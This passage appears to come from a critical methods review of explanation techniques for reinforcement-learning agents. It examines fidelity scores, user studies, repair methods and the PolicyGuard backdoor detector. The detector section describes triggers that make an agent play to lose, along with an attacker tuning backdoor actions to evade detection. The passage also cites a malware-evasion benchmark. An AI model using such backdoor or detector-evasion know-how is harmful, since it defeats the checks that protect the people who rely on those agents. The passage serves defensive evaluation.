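where *T* is the length of the episode and *d*_max is the largest possible change in the return. Lower scores are better. For example, suppose an episode has 200 steps, the run has 10, and the return changes by half the maximum. The score is log 0.05 − log 0.5 = −3.00 + 0.69 ≈ −2.30. This is the log of 0.1, which means that the share of steps with random actions is a tenth of the share of the maximum change.

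Cheng and colleagues reverse the sign in *StateMask*, so the same episode would score +2.30 and higher is better. Anyone comparing the two papers' charts has to flip the sign of one set of scores.

EDGE had the best fidelity in every setting on the three win-or-loss games, and in most settings on CartPole and Pendulum. StateMask later beat it in all ten games that Cheng and colleagues tested. This is not very surprising, because StateMask's mask learns where random actions change the return, which is almost exactly what the test measures, whereas a return predictor such as EDGE learns only from recordings of the agent's own play.

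The formula has no value when the return doesn't change, because the log of zero is undefined. In a win-or-loss game this must happen often, since each replay either reverses the result or leaves it unchanged. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues explain how they treat these replays. Adding a small constant to |*d*|/*d*_max would make the formula computable, but the choice of constant would strongly affect the score. A constant of 0.001 would add 6.9 to the score for every unchanged game, and a constant of 0.00001 would add 11.5.

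Small changes cause a milder version of this problem in games with continuous returns. If the change is 0.5 of the maximum in one episode and 0.001 in another, the average change is about 0.25. Averaging the logs instead gives the same result as a change of 0.022 in both episodes, so a replay with very little change almost cancels the effect of one with a large change.

In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues average the changes before taking the log, which removes most of the difficulty. They also replace the longest run with a fixed-width window, placed where the average importance is highest. They present the result as StateMask's fidelity score, but it is a different measure, and its values aren't comparable with StateMask's.

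The original test can also miss the step with the highest score, a fault that the fixed window corrects. If a method gives its highest score to step 150 and its next four to steps 20 to 23, the original test randomises only steps 20 to 23, because they form the longest run of consecutive steps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a better test would use several runs.

The original formula also gives better scores to short runs. Even with the changes averaged first, a run of 1 step in 200 that alters the result in 10% of games scores log(0.005 ÷ 0.1) ≈ −3.00. A run of 20 steps that alters the result in every game scores log(0.1 ÷ 1) ≈ −2.30, which is worse. A method can therefore improve its score by scattering its high importance scores across the episode so that no two are next to each other.

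### Luck after the random actions

The replay test also attributes later luck to the steps it randomises. After the random stretch, the policy finishes the game, and if it picks its actions at random, it may not repeat what it did the first time. In the button game this effect is large. Suppose the test randomises one press with a coin flip and the agent then plays on, pressing green with probability 0.9:

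| Press that the test randomises | Won games whose result changes | Lost games whose result changes | True effect on the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Step 2 | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Step 3 | 50% | 50% | −40 points |
| Step 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In lost games, the two irrelevant early presses look much more important than the press at step 3. The agent lost because it made a rare mistake, and if a replay starts before the mistake, the agent gets another chance and wins nine times in ten. An explanation that identified step 1 as the cause of every loss would therefore score higher than the correct one.

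The last column avoids this error by comparing games in which a coin flip decides the press with control games that start from the same point and let the policy choose. Grushin and colleagues call this true criticality, here with a single random action. Policies that always take their most likely action are less affected by the error, but even then an analyst should first replay some episodes without any random actions. If the return still changes, part of the measured effect is noise.

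A thorough test would apply this control at every step. With 100 replays of each kind, a 200-step episode would need 40,000 partial games, so the test is feasible only for a few episodes or a fast simulator. But it would also find critical steps that a method had scored low. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) already intervenes at every step in its tests of language-model agents.

### Random actions in new games

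Guo and colleagues also test whether the scores apply to new games. They explain 2,000 won episodes, find the 30 step numbers that most often count as critical, and force the agent to act at random at those steps in 500 games that the explanation method was not given. They describe this as an attack on the agent, but it is also a useful test because it compares win rates with and without the random actions. A lucky win on a second try therefore can't be mistaken for an effect of the chosen steps.

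Cheng and colleagues later repeated the test with EDGE's published code and with StateMask, but fixed the percentage of steps instead of the number. Their 10% setting corresponds most closely to 20 of the 200 padded steps in the EDGE tests. The table gives the change in the agent's win rate in percentage points.

| Game | EDGE, original test, 30 steps | EDGE, original test, 20 steps | EDGE, later rerun, 10% | StateMask, 10% |
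|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65.47 | −64.00 | −63.04 | −84.90 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.13 | −29.33 | −2.64 | −35.93 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −43.47 | −33.40 | −10.46 | −28.37 |

The two results for EDGE agree on Pong but not on the other games. On You-Shall-Not-Pass, the original effect was eleven times as large as the rerun's. The number of steps can't explain the difference, because even with 30% of the steps the rerun lowered the win rate by only 11.68 points. On Kick-And-Defend the gap is smaller, and the drop reached 28.51 points with 20% of the steps.

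The pattern is puzzling because the set-ups differ most on Pong. For that game, Guo and colleagues downloaded an agent trained with the A3C algorithm, while Cheng and colleagues trained their own with PPO and ended each game after one round. For the other two games, both teams took their agents from the same published collection. Unfamiliarity with EDGE is also an unlikely cause, since the two teams share members.

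The refitted EDGE may have put its weight on late step numbers. The last steps of a game often reveal the result, as the lamp does, which makes them useful for predicting the return. If a new game ends before those steps, the random actions never happen. This is a guess, because neither team lists the step numbers, but anyone who repeats the test could easily check it.

StateMask's lead therefore depends on which EDGE results are used. Compared with the rerun, StateMask does clearly better on all three games. Compared with the original 20-step figures, it leads by 21 points on Pong and 7 on You-Shall-Not-Pass, but trails by 5 on Kick-And-Defend. The rerun is the fairer comparison because both methods were tested on the same agents, but an elevenfold change in a result between two papers needs an explanation.

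Cheng and colleagues report that StateMask had larger leads in some other games. In the board game Breakthrough, its choices lowered the win rate by 88.73 points, compared with 18.90 for the next best method. In Connect 4, however, its lead over EDGE was only 2 points, less than the variation between runs.

### How many steps to randomise

The share of steps used in the test can affect which methods look good. In the Pong tests by Cheng and colleagues, ranking steps by *V* lowered the win rate by 0.40 points at 10% of the steps, 7.06 at 20% and 70.13 at 30%. The method therefore looks worthless at 10% but nearly matches EDGE's 71.07 at 30%.

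The test can't separate the methods when too many actions are random. With 30% of actions random in You-Shall-Not-Pass, StateMask and the ranking by *V* both lowered the win rate by 61.93 points, and the lazy gap lowered it by 61.87. These figures and their standard deviations are exactly what one would get if the runner normally won 62% of its games and won only one or two of 1,500 under attack. No method could lower the win rate much further. A two-legged robot that moves at random for 30% of the game probably falls over, whichever steps are randomized.

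Random steps would make a good control here, as in the AIRS tests, because a drop of 35 points is impressive only if random steps cause a much smaller drop. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report this control for this test.

Guo and colleagues compare EDGE with one very simple method on Pong. The simple method requires no training and ranks the steps of each episode by the gap in probability between the agent's most and least likely actions. With 10 steps, it lowered the win rate by 50.34 points, compared with 61.87 for EDGE. With 20 steps the figures were 61.33 and 64.00, and with 30 they were 62.33 and 65.47. EDGE did better each time, but the difference was statistically significant only with 10 steps. The other return predictors did much worse than the simple method, and the best of them lowered the win rate by 30.33 points with 30 steps.

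The comparison isn't exact, because the simple score can select different steps for each game, while EDGE uses the same step numbers in every game. Unlike EDGE, the simple score also needs the policy's action probabilities, so it doesn't work for policies that output an action directly. Still, an analyst who has those probabilities should try the simple score before fitting a Gaussian process.

### Three runs per experiment

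Both teams ran each experiment three times with different random seeds. Cheng and colleagues give standard deviations but no significance tests. Guo and colleagues call the numbers beside their averages "standard error" in one sentence and "standard deviations" in the next. With three runs, the standard deviation is 1.7 times the standard error, so readers can't tell exactly how much the results varied.

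Guo and colleagues also report *p*-values from paired *t*-tests. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were in fact equally good. With only three pairs of runs, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires the average difference to be at least 2.92 times its standard error, instead of about 1.64 with many runs. For 30 steps, the results are:

| Game | EDGE and RUDDER | EDGE and integrated gradients | EDGE and attention | EDGE and rationale network |
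|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | below 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.003 |

EDGE's advantage on Pong is convincing, but these results don't show that it beats attention on the two robot games. Its average drop on You-Shall-Not-Pass was 35.13 points and attention's was 33.93, a gap that chance could easily produce. Of the 24 comparisons on the robot games across all three choices of *K*, five have *p*-values below 0.05, another five have *p*-values that round to exactly 0.05, and the rest are higher. Guo and colleagues note that EDGE caused the largest drop in every setting but one. This is true of the averages, but chance could explain many of those leads.

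More runs would help only if they included every source of variation. Repeating the 500 games with new seeds shows how much luck affects the win rate, but not whether a newly fitted EDGE would choose the same steps. The rerun on You-Shall-Not-Pass suggests it might not. A better experiment would refit the explanation model for each run, on newly recorded episodes.

### Asking people

Both teams also ran user studies, because the explanations are meant for people. Guo and colleagues recruited 30 people, of whom 10 had never heard of explanations for reinforcement learning and 4 had published papers on the subject. They compared EDGE with a method that highlights the parts of an observation that led to each action.

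In the first task, participants watched two runners in You-Shall-Not-Pass and were asked which was well trained and which had adapted too closely to a single opponent. Of the 15 people who saw EDGE's explanations, 11 chose correctly, compared with 10 of the 15 who saw the other method's. Guo and colleagues then counted only those who chose correctly and also said the explanation had helped, which left 7 people in the EDGE group and 5 in the other. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.456).

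They conclude that the two methods are about equally useful for this task, but the study was too small to show that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between EDGE's 7 out of 15 and the other method's 5 out of 15 extends from 21 percentage points in favour of the other method to 48 in favour of EDGE. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either method helped. People may have recognised the better runner just by watching it.

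In the second task, all 30 participants saw both kinds of explanation for the same episodes and said which better helped them understand why the agent had succeeded or failed. EDGE won by 21 votes to 9. Guo and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.008, but that is the probability of 22 or more votes out of 30 if people chose at random. Including the observed count of 21 gives the correct value of about 0.021, or 0.043 for a two-sided test, so the preference is still significant, but less strongly.

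The study's participants preferred EDGE to a method built to explain single actions rather than results. This supports the idea that people who want to understand a result prefer to see important moments, but it doesn't show that EDGE chose the right ones. Participants might have voted just as often for highlighted moments that were plausible but wrong.

Cheng and colleagues made a closer comparison, between StateMask and three other methods that score time steps, including EDGE. They recruited 41 people by convenience sampling (taking whoever is easy to reach). The participants watched videos of Kick-And-Defend with the critical steps highlighted and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask got 71% of the votes (about 29 people) when the agent was nearly optimal and 59% (about 24) when it was weaker. If everyone had picked at random, it would have got about 10 votes.

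The preference is clear, but it comes from a single game in which most viewers already expect the kick to matter. Asking which explanation matches people's intuition favors methods that confirm what viewers believe. Viewers might prefer an explanation that highlighted the kick over one that correctly traced a missed shot to a bad step during the run-up. In the button game, someone who sees the lamp go dark just before every loss could easily prefer the explanation that treats the lamp as the cause.

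Cheng and colleagues conclude that their method helps users understand the agent's policy better, but they didn't test what the participants had understood. A more informative study would ask questions whose answers a simulator can check. For example, participants could watch a lost game and choose which of two moments the agent should have played differently, and researchers could then test their choice in replays. The HIGHLIGHTS studies came closer because they measured how often people picked the better agent.

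## Using the scores to repair and protect an agent

A developer who knows which steps lost a game can try to change what the agent does at those steps. The simplest repair overrides the agent's actions in a few states without changing the trained network. More involved repairs resume training the agent from its critical moments or keep misleading information from reaching it.

### A look-up table of better actions

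Guo and colleagues collect games that the target agent lost and use EDGE to find five consecutive critical steps in each. They then search for actions that would have won:

1. Replay the lost game up to the first of the five steps.
2. Take random actions at those steps and let the agent finish the game.
3. If the agent wins, store the states and the random actions in a table.
4. Do this ten times for each lost game.

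The patched agent checks the table before every move. If the current state is there, it takes the stored action. Otherwise, it follows its original policy. In tests of 500 games, this raised the win rate by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend.

The patch only works in states that recur. In the two robot games, a state is a list of 380 numbers, and Guo and colleagues count two states as the same if the differences between them add up to less than 0.0001. Limits ten times larger or smaller gave similar results. The patch therefore probably acts only when a game repeats an earlier one almost exactly, which can happen in a simulator where games start alike and the policy stays the same. A real robot with noisy sensors might never encounter a matching state.

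More searching doesn't always help. The supplement by Guo and colleagues gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, for three search budgets:

| Replays per lost game | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.75 | +2.91 | +1.21 |
| 20 | +4.84 | +3.01 | +4.02 |
| 30 | +0.80 | +2.79 | +3.92 |

Guo and colleagues explain the drop in Pong by noting that the same state can occur in both won and lost games. A stored action that turns a loss into a win may also make the agent lose a game it would have won.

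This can make the patched agent much worse than the original. Suppose that in a version of the button game, green is the correct button at step 3 in 80% of games and red in the rest. The agent always presses green and wins 80% of its games. Red was correct in every lost game, so pressing red wins in the replays, and the table stores red for step 3. Because the screen at step 3 looks the same in every game, the patched agent always presses red and wins only 20% of the time. The search can't detect the problem because it doesn't include won games. Something similar could happen in Pong, where a single screen doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

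Luck also adds bad entries to the table, because each accidental win adds actions that did nothing to cause it. If a replay of a lost game has a 5% chance of ending in a win whatever the agent does at the five steps, 10 replays produce at least one accidental win in 40% of lost games, 20 replays in 64%, and 30 in 79%.

To limit the damage, Guo and colleagues tried using the stored action only some of the time. They ran the original Pong agent for 500 games and counted those in which it met a state from the table and then lost. This happened in 14% of the games, so the patched agent takes the stored action with probability 0.14 and its own action otherwise.

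This reduced both the harm from bad tables and the benefit from good ones. When a rationale network chose the steps, the patch lowered the win rate by 1.77 points instead of 3.66. When EDGE chose them, the gain was 1.28 points instead of 2.75. Both effects fell by about half, rather than to 14% of their original size, perhaps because a stored sequence can cover five steps. An agent that meets all five has a 53% chance of using at least one stored action (1 − 0.86⁵).

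In the button game with the hidden rule, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.2. The agent would then win 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of its games, which is much better than 20% but worse than with no patch. One probability for the whole table can't separate good entries from bad ones. It would be better to test each entry in new games that reach its state, and keep it only if the stored action wins more often than the agent's own.

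Guo and colleagues also tried training the policy network to take the stored actions. This barely worked, because the network often forgot what it had learned. The same weights determine the agent's actions in all states, and training on a few repaired states doesn't penalise changes to its actions in other states. Guo and colleagues suggest adding rewards for correct actions at the critical steps instead, but leave this for future work.

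### Restarting training at critical states

If a simulator can restore earlier states, a developer can have the agent practise from the critical ones. *StateMask* includes a repair method that resets the game to these states and continues training from there. This leaves fewer steps between a critical decision and the final reward, so other decisions add less noise to what the agent learns.

Training the agent only on the middle of games is risky. Suppose it has to cross a hall to reach a locked door, and every training episode starts at the door. If the updates make the agent worse at crossing the hall, the problem won't show up in training, even though it will affect every real game.

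Cheng and colleagues designed RICE to avoid this. It draws starting states from the mixture

$$\mu(s) = \beta\,\hat d(s) + (1-\beta)\,\rho(s),$$

where ρ is the game's ordinary distribution of starting states and *d̂* is the distribution of critical states. With β = 0.25, three quarters of the episodes still start in the hall, so training corrects the agent if it gets worse there.

To find a critical starting state, RICE lets the original agent play an episode and takes the state that the mask network rates highest. From whichever state it starts, the agent then trains with PPO on the reward

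$$R'_t = R_t + \lambda\,\lVert f(s_{t+1}) - \hat f(s_{t+1})\rVert^2 .$$

The second term rewards exploration. The network *f* has fixed random weights, and *f̂* learns to imitate its outputs in the states that the agent visits. The imitation is poor in new states, so the agent gets a bonus for visiting them, and the bonus shrinks as they become familiar.

Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on four simulated robots and four applications. In selfish mining, the agent decides when to reveal withheld cryptocurrency blocks. In network defence, the agent protects computers against an intruder, and the original agent had won a public competition. The malware agent alters malicious programs to evade a detector, and its figures are success rates in percent. Higher is better in every row, so −20 is better than −24.

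| Task | Original agent | More PPO training | Critical states only | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,139 |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 17.03 |
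| Malware | 42.20 | 49.33 | 50.13 | 57.53 |

RICE did best on every task, though on three of the robots it beat ordinary further training by less than 1%. *StateMask*'s method (the "critical states only" column) made the agent worse in network defence and driving. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

The table alone doesn't prove that, because *StateMask*'s method also lacks the exploration bonus. Cheng and colleagues tested it more directly by varying only the share of episodes that RICE started from critical states. Performance was low both when all episodes started from critical states and when none did. In the four applications, shares of up to one half worked best. The exploration bonus mattered too, but its exact size made little difference.

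RICE can still choose unhelpful states because, as Cheng and colleagues note, a state may be critical even when the agent already acts perfectly there. For example, a button agent that always presses green has nothing to learn at step 3. RICE's mask can also miss the agent's worst mistakes, as in the button games where the agent ignored the sign for red.

The method also depends on which states the original agent visits, since every critical state comes from one of its episodes. If the agent never gets near a good solution, the explanation can't help, and Cheng and colleagues say RICE then amounts to training with the exploration bonus alone. They give the game Mountain Car as an example.

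### What the theory behind RICE assumes

Cheng and colleagues derive a limit on how far the retrained agent can fall short of an optimal one. Let *V*\*(ρ) and *V*′(ρ) be the expected returns of the optimal and the retrained agent from ordinary starting states. Let *d*\*(*s*) be the discounted share of time that the optimal agent spends in state *s*. Finally, suppose that the best single action in each state would improve on the retrained agent's policy by less than ε on average, over the states it visits when it starts from μ. Then

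$$V^*(\rho) - V'(\rho) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)} .$$

The ratio is large if the optimal agent spends much of its time in states where training rarely starts. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the bound is too loose to predict how well an agent will do. Cheng and colleagues use the bound to argue that critical states are better starting points than random ones, an argument that requires two more assumptions.

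One is that an agent with a higher return always covers the optimal agent's states at least as well as one with a lower return. They check this in a world with two states, but it fails in other simple cases. Suppose the left room has a puzzle worth 10 points and the right room has 1 free point. An agent that can't solve the puzzle and picks a room by coin flip earns 0.5 points on average. An agent that goes right 99% of the time earns 0.99, but it almost never sees the room an optimal agent would choose. RICE is supposed to get agents out of this kind of dead end.

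The other claim is that picking critical states amounts to following a better policy. The proof multiplies the frequency of each state and action by a weight that increases with *Q*. But the mask receives only the state, so all actions in that state get the same weight. This changes how often each state occurs but not what the agent does there, so the policy is no better. Cheng and colleagues say the mask takes the action into account implicitly, but that isn't enough to make the proof work.

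The bound doesn't explain the benefit of mixing either. The last step of the proof drops the ordinary starting states by replacing μ with β*d̂*. The resulting limit is proportional to 1/β, so it is lowest when every episode starts from a critical state, but that worked badly in practice. The evidence for RICE therefore comes from its experiments.

### Hiding a misleading opponent

Some agents lose because an opponent has learned to confuse them. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, an adversarial blocker can beat the runner by falling to the ground. This makes the runner behave strangely and fall over too, although the blocker isn't in its way.

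Guo and colleagues fitted EDGE to the runner's games against such a blocker. In the lost game they show, the steps with the blocker's strange movements have the highest scores. In the won game, similar movements score lower and don't disturb the runner. The researchers concluded that the runner might do better if it couldn't see the blocker at those moments, so they hid the blocker from it at the critical steps of lost games.

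The runner's win rate rose by 35.30 percentage points with steps chosen by EDGE. The same defence raised it by 25.42 points with steps chosen by a rationale network, 25.10 with attention, 12.69 with a saliency method and 8.54 with RUDDER. EDGE's lead over each of them was statistically significant (*p* ≤ 0.008), though each method was run only three times.

This is a much larger improvement than any of the look-up tables achieved, and it needs no retraining. But a runner that can't see its opponent may collide with a blocker that stays standing, so a developer should also measure the win rate against ordinary opponents. The defence may also be easy to evade. If it hides the opponent at the same time steps in every episode, as it would with EDGE's global weights, a blocker that learns those steps could fall a little earlier or later.

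### Detecting a backdoor while the agent plays

An attacker who can influence training may plant a *backdoor*, which makes an agent behave normally until it meets a secret trigger and then play to lose. The trigger can be a small patch of pixels on the screen or a particular sequence of movements by an opponent. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, June 2026) tries to detect such behaviour within a few steps, before the agent has lost.

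*PolicyGuard* assumes that the defender can watch the agent's states and actions but can't inspect its network. The defender also needs a trigger-free environment in which to record the normal episodes used to fit EDGE's Gaussian process. *PolicyGuard* treats high variance at a step as a warning. To score a step during a game, it creates many artificial episodes, each joining the game so far to the ending of a different recorded game. It calculates the current step's variance in each one, discards the highest and lowest quarters of these values, and averages the rest. Accuracy stopped improving at about 64 artificial episodes.

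Guo and Huang tested this on three Atari games with pixel triggers and four two-player robot games with movement triggers. They also tested "hard-coded" backdoors, in which the attacker adds a separate losing policy and a simple rule that activates it. The table gives the average AUROC for telling backdoor steps from normal ones. SHINE and STRIP are earlier detection methods.

| Method | What it needs | Pixel trigger | Movement trigger | Hard-coded, pixel | Hard-coded, movement |
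|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | steps so far | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | complete episode | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| STRIP | action probabilities | 0.900 | n/a | 0.482 | n/a |

STRIP detects ordinary pixel backdoors better than *PolicyGuard* does, but it does no better than chance on hard-coded ones. *PolicyGuard* works on both because it uses only the agent's behaviour. The test is fairly demanding because it uses only the first four steps after the trigger, while the agents usually needed at least seven bad steps in a row to lose an Atari game and at least ten to lose a robot game.

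False alarms are a bigger problem than these averages suggest. Against Q-Inception, a recent backdoor attack, *PolicyGuard* caught 75% of the backdoor steps in Pong but also flagged 10% of the normal ones. At that rate, a clean game of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms. If only one step in a hundred came from a backdoor, 93% of all alarms would be false.

A defender could raise the alarm only when at least three of the last four steps look suspicious. If errors at different steps were independent, this rule would still catch 74% of attacks within four steps, and it would raise a false alarm in only 0.4% of four-step stretches without an attack. But errors at neighbouring steps are probably related, so the real improvement would be smaller.

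The method also can't distinguish malicious behaviour from rare behaviour. The variance depends on a limited number of inducing points, so it can stay high in an unusual but harmless state even if the defender records many more episodes, although Guo and Huang argue that the variance of normal steps then approaches zero. To prove that backdoor steps score higher, they assume that these steps lie farther from the inducing points, which is most of what they need to prove. In their experiments, detection became much worse when they added strong random noise to the states.

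An attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid it. Guo and Huang simulated this in two robot games by adjusting the backdoor actions until their variance matched that of normal play. With up to 40% of the training data poisoned, the agent failed to learn the backdoor. With more poisoned data, the backdoor began to work, but the agent became worse at normal play and its variance rose again. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one way of adapting the attack.

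*PolicyGuard* detects suspicious steps but doesn't correct them. Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default action after an alarm, but false alarms would then hurt the agent's performance if the default performs poorly. They haven't tested the method outside simulators.

### How much the explanation contributes

A repair can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. More training may help wherever it starts, and a search through lost games may find winning actions even at steps that the explanation method chose badly. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers have to change only how the steps are chosen and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

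RICE has the best test of this kind. Cheng and colleagues replaced the critical states with randomly chosen states from the same agent's episodes and left everything else unchanged. The last column gives the share of RICE's improvement that remained:

| Task | Gain from random states | Gain from critical states | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90 | 104 | 86% |
| Walker2d | 201 | 214 | 94% |
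| Reacher | 2.68 | 3.13 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 108 | 115 | 94% |
| Selfish mining | 0.73 | 2.20 | 33% |
| Network defence | −2.30 | 3.62 | none |
| Driving | 1.42 | 6.73 | 21% |
| Malware | 6.40 | 15.33 | 42% |

For the robots, the explanation accounts for at most 14% of the gain. It contributes much more in the applications, where random restarts even made the network-defence agent worse. The malware result is less certain because the two versions differ by only about one standard deviation. The four robot tasks used dense rewards, which give feedback throughout the episode. Cheng and colleagues report a clear advantage for their explanation in two versions of the tasks with sparse rewards.

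The look-up tables have no control with random steps, but Guo and colleagues built them with several explanation methods. With ten replays per lost game, the changes in win rate were:

| Game | RUDDER | Saliency | Attention | Rationale network | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1.89 | −1.13 | −0.58 | −3.66 | +2.75 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +1.76 | +0.92 | +0.44 | +1.68 | +2.91 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +0.96 | +1.17 | +0.57 | +1.21 | +1.21 |

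EDGE's lead over all four rivals is statistically significant only in You-Shall-Not-Pass. In Kick-And-Defend, the rationale network did just as well as EDGE, although random actions at the steps it ranked highest had hardly affected the kicker. Evidently, a method can find steps where the agent can improve without finding steps where it can easily lose.

The saliency result for Pong also casts doubt on the size of these gains. Guo and colleagues state in their supplement that this method found no winning actions, so its table was empty and its results were all zero. Yet the results they list for it are −1.13, −1.91 and −2.38 for the three search budgets. If the table was empty, the patched agent was identical to the original, and chance alone produced a difference nearly as large as EDGE's gain of 2.75 points.

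The choice of steps matters when hiding the blocker, since the gains range from 8.54 to 35.30 points. But without tests that hide it at random steps or throughout the game, we can't tell how much of the 35.30-point gain comes from identifying the right moments and how much comes from the agent seeing less of the blocker. *PolicyGuard* provides no evidence on this question, because it uses EDGE's Gaussian process but does not use the weights that serve as EDGE's explanation.

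Even RICE's control does not rule out that critical states tend to come from a particular part of the episode, such as shortly before a crash, and that any state from that part would be an equally good place to restart. Restarting from random states in the same part of other episodes would test this.
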